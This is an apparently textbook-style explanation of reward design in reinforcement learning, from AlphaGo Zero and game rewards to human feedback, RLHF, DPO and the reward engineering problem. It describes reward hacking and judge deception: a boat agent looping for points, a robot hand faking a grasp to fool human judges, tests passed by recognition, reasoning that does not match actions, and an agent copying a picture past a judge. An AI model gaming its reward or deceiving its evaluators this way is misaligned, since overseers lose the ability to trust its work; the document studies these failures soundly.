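A supervised loss on human moves penalises a network for preferring a better move than the one the human played. Suppose a professional plays move A in a position where move B is stronger. If the network lowers its probability for A from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises its probability for B by 0.3, its loss rises from 0.51 to 1.20. Its chance of winning also rises, so a reward for winning favours the change.

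AlphaGo Zero's games contain many moves of this kind. The program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose previously unknown variations instead. It also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, a way of capturing stones in a long diagonal chase, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in training.

For these games, the designers specified what counts as winning, and training found ways to win that they could not have demonstrated or described. A reward can therefore specify a goal even when nobody knows the best way to reach it. The designers needed a correct rule for deciding who won, but they did not need to be good at Go.

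A system that starts with human examples can still make such discoveries. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the original AlphaGo played move 37, which it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses the move as its example of a creative solution that no human would have recommended.

### What games supply

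*Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that board games suit this kind of research because they are complex but have clear measures of performance, and because a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the result. A program can work out who won a game of Go in a fraction of a second, and the result isn't a matter of opinion. Even so, Silver and colleagues had to choose the scoring rules carefully. Human scoring methods don't give a definite result if play stops before the players have settled their territories, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a stricter scoring system than the one used in its matches.

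The simulator matters as much as the score. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the things they gave AlphaGo Zero, which used the rules to work out where each simulated move would lead, though Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, writes that AlphaZero learned Go without ever being taught them. A game of 200 moves takes AlphaGo Zero about 320,000 simulations, and a mistake in any of them does no damage. Harris also reports a contrasting case from the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, in which a system learning by trial and error to steer the protons in the Large Hadron Collider could melt the beam pipe with one bad attempt.

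Two-player games also supply opponents of the right strength. A program that plays against itself wins about half its games at every stage of training, and a win-or-lose reward carries the most information at that win rate. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with play against a fixed opponent for training a language model on simple games. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a model from Google, the learner won 0% of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. Against a slightly earlier copy of itself, it won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% at the same steps. The fixed opponent was useless at first because the learner never beat it. Later, the learner learned to exploit its weaknesses and stopped improving at other tasks.

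Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that these conditions explain why the methods stayed in games for so long. Their list of successes includes poker, Stratego and Gran Turismo, all of which have a simulator and a precisely defined reward. Real tasks are open-ended and often have several goals that are hard to define. Researchers then turned to human text, which covers far more tasks, and largely set this kind of training aside.

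### Where rewards failed in games

Even in games, the score may not match the goal. Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

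The boat's circling and AlphaGo's move 37 came from the same process, in which training found behaviour that earned more reward and that the designers had not expected. Move 37 was welcome because AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was the whole goal, while the boat was rewarded for points, which were only a stand-in for winning the race. Leike and colleagues conclude that a system has to understand its user's intentions to tell creative solutions from degenerate ones; the boat's reward contained no information about those intentions.

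Other rewards are correct but too rare to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, swing on a rope and jump over a moving skull before picking up a key, which earns the first points. DeepMind's 2015 agent explored by occasionally pressing buttons at random, which almost never produces such a long sequence of correct moves, and it scored 0.

Researchers made progress by adding a reward for exploring. In a method that Burda and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2018, a network with random, fixed parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar screens, and the agent receives a bonus based on the size of the error. This bonus led the agent into new rooms, and its average score passed that of human players even though it had no demonstrations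 to learn from.

The bonus is not potential-based, so it can change which behaviour is best. Burda and colleagues saw this in trained agents, which sometimes kept jumping back and forth over a skull. Surviving next to a dangerous object was hard, so the agents had seldom seen those screens and still received a bonus for them.

Go programs have a different weakness, although their reward is exactly right. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a leading program that learned mostly through self-play. They trained an opponent only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict the replies. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

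The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it. The method is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program.

Self-play is the likely cause. KataGo trained against versions of itself, which rarely built such rings on purpose, so it seldom lost a game by mishandling them. Later versions trained on examples of the attack, but Tseng and colleagues found that new opponents could still beat the defences they tested. The designers of AlphaStar had tried to prevent this problem by training extra opponents to look for flaws in the main program. Even when a reward defines the right behaviour in every position, the system learns that behaviour only for positions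 like those it meets in training.

### "Reward is Enough"

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues go much further, proposing that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To get enough food, it needs to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its stores, plan for winter and deal with other squirrels that steal. It doesn't need a separate reward for memory or planning, because each ability helps it eat.

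*Reward is Enough* conjectures that a sufficiently powerful learner in a sufficiently complex environment would develop general intelligence by learning from a reward, and it offers AlphaZero as evidence. Researchers had previously studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them from a reward for winning. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need to develop general intelligence.

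One objection is that the claim can be true without being useful. Leike and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists for any acceptable way of behaving. The system receives this reward only if everything it has done so far is on a list of acceptable histories, but anyone who could write that list would already know how the system should behave. *Reward is Enough* avoids this problem by relying on simple rewards such as food or victory. The environment then has to require the abilities the system is meant to learn, and no one knows how to build an environment that requires everything people can do. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without learning anything about language, because chess does not require it.

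Vamplew and colleagues also object that giving a powerful system a single goal is dangerous. Silver and Sutton, who both contributed to *Reward is Enough*, accept part of this point in their later essay. They still think one reward might produce broad intelligence, but they acknowledge that users do not seem able to steer a system that pursues one fixed reward. They suggest letting users adjust the reward, which makes it depend on human judgement again.

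Developments in AI since 2021 give mixed support to the hypothesis. The most general systems learned first from human text rather than from reward. But reward training has since improved them a great deal, starting with subjects where a computer can check the work as reliably as it can score a game.

### Checkable rewards in mathematics and code

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof, written in a formal language such as Lean, only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game in which each step is a move and completing a correct proof earns the reward. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the checker.

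In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days of computing. Proving a theorem involves no opponent whose skill keeps the difficulty right, so AlphaProof practised on easier variations of a hard problem before solving it.

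DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied checkable rewards to ordinary text in 2025. It trained its model R1-Zero from a pretrained language model, without supervised fine-tuning. The model earned a reward if its final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer or its code passed a set of tests, and an equally weighted reward for using the required format. Its first-attempt success rate on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became longer, and it began to check and revise its work without being taught to by demonstration.

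R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero in this respect, but it did not start from random behaviour. Its pretraining text included people checking their work, so training may again have selected among existing habits. Its reasoning was also hard to read and mixed several languages, problems that the reward did not cover. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of demonstrations and added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward lowered performance slightly.

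DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a reward model for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it expected the policy to exploit a reward model's errors during long training. But a fixed rule that checks only the final answer also rewards a wrong argument that happens to reach the right number, and a program can pass a set of tests by recognising them instead of solving the general problem. Like the boat's targets, test results are only a proxy for the real goal, which here is working code. A proof checker has fewer such gaps, but it can only confirm that a proof fits the formal statement, which may be easier to prove than the original problem if the translation was wrong.

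### Training language models on games

If training on mathematics problems with checkable answers improves a model's reasoning, training on games might do the same without anyone having to write problems. Liu and colleagues trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a trading game, rewarding only the result. They tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%.

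Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as going through the possible cases one by one. It did this in 72% of late game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions. Another language model classified the texts, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

Part of the gain may have come from something simpler, learning to follow instructions or give answers in the required form, which would raise a model's scores on almost any test. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that chose moves at random won 24.5%. A model that does worse than chance is probably failing at one of these basics. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers, attributes some of the rapid early improvement in its training runs to learning the format. A model that had already trained on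 reasoning also gained much less, rising from 60.4% to 61.8%, although fine-tuning it on the larger model's games lowered its score to 58.3%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 new games and checked them automatically. They first fine-tuned each model on games that a larger model played against itself, including the larger model's reasoning, and only then used self-play with rewards. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of reasoning and knowledge:

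| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning on the larger model's games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations. The reasoning in them was what helped, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kind of data with only the moves lowered its score to 28.8. Liu and colleagues found that self-play did better than fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with this result. However, Li and colleagues always began self-play with a fine-tuned model, so their figures do not show how much self-play could achieve without the demonstrations. The benefit of games also varied. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct scored 53.7 after fine-tuning on ordinary reasoning problems, compared with 47.9 with games.

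In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence for rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 game tasks, mostly single-player puzzles and arcade games, with no demonstrations from a larger model. It then solved 63.48% of a set of Reasoning Gym problems, more than versions trained with rewards on mathematics or code. But Reasoning Gym has a category of games and many other short puzzles, so it may favour a model trained on games over one trained on competition mathematics.

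Higher scores do not show that a model has understood a game. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that a reward for winning can teach card-game rules such as "King beats Queen", which are useless elsewhere. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked for this problem in three small models, which they trained with rewards to find the best move in noughts and crosses. The best model chose a correct move 73% of the time when the prompt described the board in words, but only 44% when it showed the same board as a diagram. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Inside the model, the signals for whose turn it was and how far the game had gone were the clearest, while those for threats and symmetry stayed weak.

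Those gains show that the models learned something about the game beyond the answer format, because untrained models that had to use the same format found the best move at most 8% of the time. What they learned depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The trained models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned from calculated best moves instead of self-play, so larger models that learn from opponents may do better.

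A model's written reasoning can also fail to match its play. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a language model to name the best chess move and then trained it with rewards. It played well, but its reasoning often did not match the move it chose. Models that had first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning did match. Both kinds of model would earn about the same reward for good moves, so the difference in their reasoning had to come from the demonstrations they had first learned from.

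## How human judgement is turned into a reward

No rule supplies the reward for a good summary or a tidy room, as one does in a game, so people have to supply it. In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the system act and presses one key for praise and another for blame. The way people give praise does not suit training the system to maximise total reward, with praise counted as positive and blame as negative, even though this seems the natural method.

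### Praise as communication

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog started in the bottom left corner and was supposed to reach a house in the top right by going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were a garden it had to avoid. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1).

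Suppose an owner praises every correct step, scolds the dog for stepping into the garden or walking through it, and praises it for coming out. The dog could then walk in a loop:

| Move | Response |
|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 |
| Right along the path | +0.5 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 |
| Down through the garden | −0.5 |
| Left, back to the start | +0.5 |
| Whole loop | +1 |

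A dog that walks straight to the house takes four steps and earns a total reward of 2. If it goes round the loop once before going in, it earns 3, and if it keeps looping forever, its total reward has no limit. Discounting future rewards does not necessarily make walking straight to the house the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, looping forever is worth about 2.04, while walking straight to the house is worth about 1.72.

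Participants' responses to these six moves added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Their praise had the same flaw as the naive bonus for the delivery robot, which earned more with each extra lap. Only one person gave feedback that suited a dog trying to maximise its rewards. Nearly half praised any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth.

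Thirty-five participants said that a dog would rather get two scoldings followed by four praises than no response at all, which suggests they thought dogs weigh praise against blame. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to communicate that an action was correct, and expect the learner to understand it that way.

The loops also appeared when people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, though less often. On the last day, 24 of 37 participants gave a positive total for the loop. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether the mixture of words and treats had caused the effect. Of 40 people who could use only physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, 36 created loops, as did 35 of another 40 who could use only verbal ones. People seem to interpret punishment as communication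 too. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a painful one if it carries the same message.

### TAMER

A learner can avoid the loop by treating praise as feedback on what it has just done. TAMER, the early system for learning from a trainer's scores, works this way. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) trained it to predict the trainer's response to each action in each state. This is supervised learning, with the trainer's past responses as the correct answers. The system then takes the action with the highest predicted response, ignoring any praise it might get later.

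Knox and Stone argue that a trainer already considers the long-term effects of an action before praising it. On the tile next to the house, the dog's owner praises a step into the house and scolds a step into the garden. TAMER compares only those responses, so it chooses the step into the house. The same assumption removes most of the credit assignment problem, because the trainer responds to particular actions within a second or so. When actions come too fast for the trainer to respond to each one, TAMER spreads the credit over several recent actions.

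Nine people pressed two keys to train TAMER to play the puzzle game Tetris. From their feedback, it learned to clear about 66 lines per game by the third game. An earlier method that learned from the game's score needed 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

A system can outperform the person who trains it. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a neural network to predict the trainer's responses in an Atari bowling game. After 15 minutes of training, most of the systems played better than the people who trained them.

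### Praise that depends on the learner's skill

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same response whenever it occurs. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with another virtual dog. Participants watched the dog complete a task twice, badly, tolerably or well. In the third attempt, every dog took the tolerable route, which avoided the forbidden area but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to the first step of that attempt was:

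| Earlier behaviour | Average response |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Tolerable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

A reward function that depends only on the state and the action would have to give this step the same number every time. The participants responded positively when the step was an improvement and negatively otherwise, so their responses depended on the dog's policy, which changes during training.

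MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that a trainer's feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is the action's value minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose a dog can take a bad, tolerable or good route, worth 1, 2 and 3. The tolerable route has an advantage of about +1 for a dog that almost always takes the bad route, and about −1 for a dog that almost always takes the good one. An action's advantage shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which would explain why trainers praise a familiar success less.

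COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses this idea. If the trainer gives feedback f after action a in state s, COACH moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

f × ∇log π(a | s)

This is the policy-gradient update with the trainer's feedback, f, in place of the reward minus the baseline. The feedback already accounts for the baseline because the trainer reacts to whether the action was better than usual. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the method converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

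MacGlashan and colleagues compared TAMER and COACH on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many quick presses of the praise button, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once, it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a lot of praise for staying still, so a single press was less than it predicted and lowered the prediction. With COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. The robot learned all five behaviours in the study with COACH, each in under two minutes. However, one of the researchers did the training, so the study demonstrates that COACH can work but isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

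Real feedback only roughly matches the advantage. When a dog repeats its usual tolerable route, the advantage is about zero, yet participants gave it −18.3. In Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, people kept praising correct steps after the dog had mastered the task. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that COACH can learn poor policies under several kinds of feedback, including feedback equal to the advantage. It also proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

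Both methods also need a person to watch the system while it learns. That is practical for a robot that learns in two minutes, but not for a system that needs thousands of hours of play to learn a video game. A model that predicts the person's judgements can score all of that play if it can learn from a small number of them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons are a good source of such judgements, because people often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give each a consistent score. To turn comparisons into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each item has a positive strength s, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

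P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

A score r can be any number, positive or negative, if the strength is e to the power of r. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)]) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

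A reward model learns to score items by minimizing a supervised loss. When a judge prefers item A to item B, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is about 0.31 when the judge prefers A and 1.31 when the judge prefers B. Gradient descent raises the preferred item's score and lowers the other's, and the changes are larger when the judge's choice was unlikely given the scores.

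### Learning from comparisons in 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this model to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. The reward model gave a reward to each moment in a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of these rewards. Because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random.

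While the policy trained on the predicted rewards, people compared clips from its recent play, and the reward model trained on their answers. The researchers kept the true score out of training and used it only to measure the results.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reward training on eight simulated robotics tasks. For seven Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the researchers also tested a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more points. The results varied by game:

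- In BeamRider and Pong, training with the simulated judge matched or came close to training on the true score with only 3,300 comparisons.
- In Seaquest and Q*bert, the simulated judge led to a similar level of play, but more slowly. With human judges, the system failed to finish the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, the system improved a good deal with the simulated judge but never caught up.
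- In the racing game Enduro, human judges did better than the true score. The game gives points for overtaking, which a beginner hardly ever manages by chance, but people also preferred clips in which the car was making progress towards the others.

Human judges can supply helpful intermediate rewards that a game's score lacks, and they can specify tasks for which nobody has written a reward. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. But judges can only reward what they see. In related work, a simulated hand learned to look as if it had grasped an object.

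The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When the simulated judge compared only clips from the start of training, the reward model did not learn to score the situations that the policy reached later. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made rallies extremely long.

People may also not judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that differences in regret predict people's choices better than differences in total reward. For example, a judge may prefer a driver who recovers well from a bad position to one who wastes a good position, even if the second driver earns more reward during the clip. This fits the finding that praise depends on what the judge expected.

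### RLHF for language models

Developers of language models use the same method with replies in place of clips:

1. They fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations. This gives the starting policy.
2. The model writes two or more replies to each of many prompts, and people choose the better ones.
3. They train a reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of probabilities for the next token.
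4. The policy writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method trains the policy on the scores, with a KL penalty.

Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's replies and repeat the last steps. In Lambert's outline of the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model is trained on about 100,000 comparisons, ten times the number of demonstrations.

RLHF therefore uses a supervised objective first and then a reward objective. The reward model is trained with a supervised loss that treats the judge's choice as the right answer. The policy is then trained only on the reward model's scores, which predict how a judge would rate replies that no judge has read. These scores become less reliable as the replies move away from those that people compared, so the KL penalty is partly a precaution against over-optimisation.

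### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalty also determines which policy is best. For a single prompt, let π₀ be the starting policy and β the constant that multiplies the KL divergence. Training raises

J(π) = sum over replies y of π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

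Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β × log Z

Substituting this into J cancels the starting policy and leaves

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

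In the earlier example, the model has two equally likely replies, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. When β is 1, the weights are 0.5 × 2.72 and 0.5 × 1, so the best policy chooses A 73% of the time. Its average reward minus the penalty is about 0.62, compared with 0.53 for a policy that chooses A 90% of the time. The best probability of A is 62% when β is 2 and more than 99.99% when β is 0.1.

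Developers can't compute π* directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. RLHF samples replies and adjusts the policy to bring it closer to π*.

### Direct Preference Optimization

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid both Z and the separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the formula that gives the reward in terms of the best policy. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β × log Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels:

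r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the judges' choices. In the example with β at 1, the policy that chooses A 73% of the time has log ratios of about 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. The difference is 1, so the policy predicts that judges will prefer A 73% of the time, as a reward model with scores of 1 and 0 would.

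The loss is supervised, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar loss to sequences of actions. Its score is a multiple of the policy's log-probability, and the formula doesn't include a starting policy.

A fixed set of comparisons does not fully determine the policy's behaviour. Suppose replies A and B each start with a probability of 10%, judges prefer A, and training lowers A to 5% and B to 1%. With β at 1, the policy's predicted chance that judges prefer A rises from 50% to 83%, so the loss falls, even though the policy now gives A half as often. The 14 percentage points of probability that A and B lost have moved to replies that no judge compared. If the policy writes its own replies during training, a reward model can score such replies too.

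### Why two stages can still do better

In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Swamy and colleagues (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2025) found that training with a reward model and newly written summaries did better than DPO on fixed comparisons. There was no obvious reason to expect this, because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and neither it nor the policy's new replies add information about what people prefer. The paper also proves that the two methods lead to equally good policies under idealised conditions, the main one being that policies and reward models can represent the same set of preferences.

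They find most support for the explanation that judging is often easier than writing. A simple rule, such as "mentions the unpaid rent and the question", may be enough to recognise a good summary, while a policy that writes one has to get every word right. A limited set of comparisons can be enough to learn the rule. Reward training then searches only for policies that do well by that rule, whereas DPO has to find a good policy among all those that fit the comparisons.

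If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, and the advantage largely vanished. The result supports their account for summaries, but two stages may not be better for every task.

### What a comparison cannot identify

Both routes rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which treats an even split between judges as a sign that two replies are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that the difference may instead be large but hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Xing models this by multiplying the true difference in quality by the judge's attention:

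log-odds of preferring A = default + attention × [R(A) − R(B)]

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins. R is the score a judge would give after considering everything relevant, and the default covers habits such as favouring familiar formats. If the default is zero, a difference in R of 2 and an attention of 0.1 give log-odds of 0.2, so 55% of judges prefer A. A difference of 0.2 and an attention of 1 give the same result. Collecting more votes cannot distinguish the two cases, but response times might, since people tend to take longer over close calls.

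If attention is the same for every pair, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking survives. If it varies, the ranking can be wrong even when most judges are right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and judges notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the others. At one setting of the model, 100 judgements of each pair would come out roughly like this:

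| Pair | Votes for the better reply | Votes for the worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 88 | 12 |

When people compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their total wins. A has 120 wins and B has 128, so the reward model scores B above A, and training on its scores will favour B.

Xing looked for this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If every model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A, would add up to zero apart from chance. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the part of the data that no set of scores could explain was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each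 side. Single scores therefore describe the average vote fairly well, but they may still fail on the pairs that matter most, where one answer has a serious hidden fault.

Varying attention could cause the excess, but so could differences in taste among the many people who vote. If equal numbers of judges rank three replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three replies the same score.

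### When judges disagree

Even with two replies, averaging judgements hides disagreement between judges. Suppose 60% of judges always prefer a blunt answer and 40% always prefer a gentle one. The reward model scores the blunt answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if every judge were unsure and chose the blunt answer 60% of the time.

The optimal policy under the KL penalty can then give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority is small. If the answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the optimal policy gives the blunt answer 60% of the time, which matches the judges' split. If β is 0.1, it gives the blunt answer about 98% of the time, so the minority almost never gets the answer it prefers.

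Comparisons also lose most of the information about how strongly people feel. Suppose the blunt answer is 2 points better than the gentle one for the majority and 5 points worse for the minority, and that each judge chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The majority picks the blunt answer 88% of the time and the minority less than 1% of the time. The blunt answer wins about 53% of all comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher. But if points mean the same for both groups, the average person is 0.8 points better off with the gentle answer. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the result because each person can only choose one answer or the other.

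Some users prefer gentle answers and others prefer blunt ones. A reward model can learn both preferences if the prompt shows which group the user belongs to. For instance, someone who has just lost a job might want a gentle answer, while someone who asks for faults in a business plan might want a blunt one. When the prompt doesn't make this clear, the developers have to decide whose preference to follow or let the model ask the user.

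## When the judge knows less than the system being judged

A judge who knows exactly what they want can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't tell whether they got it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, with people judging videos of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

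The researchers could make that repair because they noticed the trick and knew what a real grasp looks like. A judge might not notice a trick, or know what good work looks like, when judging a long proof, a large program or a summary of a book they have not read.

### The reward engineering problem

Christiano has posed the general version of this problem. An agent acts, producing a transcript of its actions. Someone evaluates the transcript and returns a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent is trained to increase that reward. The task is to find a way to evaluate transcripts so that the highest-scoring behaviour is also good.

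Christiano calls this the reward engineering problem, a name he takes from Daniel Dewey. In an earlier Arbital note, *Reward engineering*, he used the name more broadly, for replacing an objective that is hard to optimise with a convenient, learned stand-in. A reward model that predicts human judgements is one such stand-in.

To simplify the problem, Christiano assumes that the judge is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions, and he ignores the cost of consulting the judge. The obvious method is then direct supervision, in which the judge reads the transcript and estimates how good it is. Christiano says this works only if the judge knows more than the agent about what is good. In that case, the agent's best guess about the score is also its best guess about the true quality, and it cannot raise one without the other.

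Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition in statistical terms. The score must be an efficient estimate of the true value, relative to the agent. The judge may make errors, as long as the agent cannot predict them. Suppose a judge's scores are too high by 1 half the time and too low by 1 the other half, with no pattern the agent can detect. The errors cancel on average, so the agent still does best by producing good work.

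A judge that is smarter than the agent can still know less than the agent does about the agent's own action. The computation that produced the action is evidence about it, and the judge may never see that computation.

### The copied picture

Christiano gives the example of an agent that is asked to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent only has to look at one picture to do this, but the judge has to compare the result with every picture the agent might have used. If there are ten million of them and each comparison takes a second, the check takes about 116 days. Even a judge more intelligent than the agent has this problem, because the judge doesn't know which picture the agent copied.

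Suppose the agent's own drawings deserve 6 out of 10. A copied masterpiece deserves 2, because originality matters, but it looks like a 9. If the judge recognises one copy in twenty, copying earns an average of

0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 2 = 8.65

so training will favour copying. The judge's errors no longer cancel out, because they always favour copies and the agent knows when it is copying.

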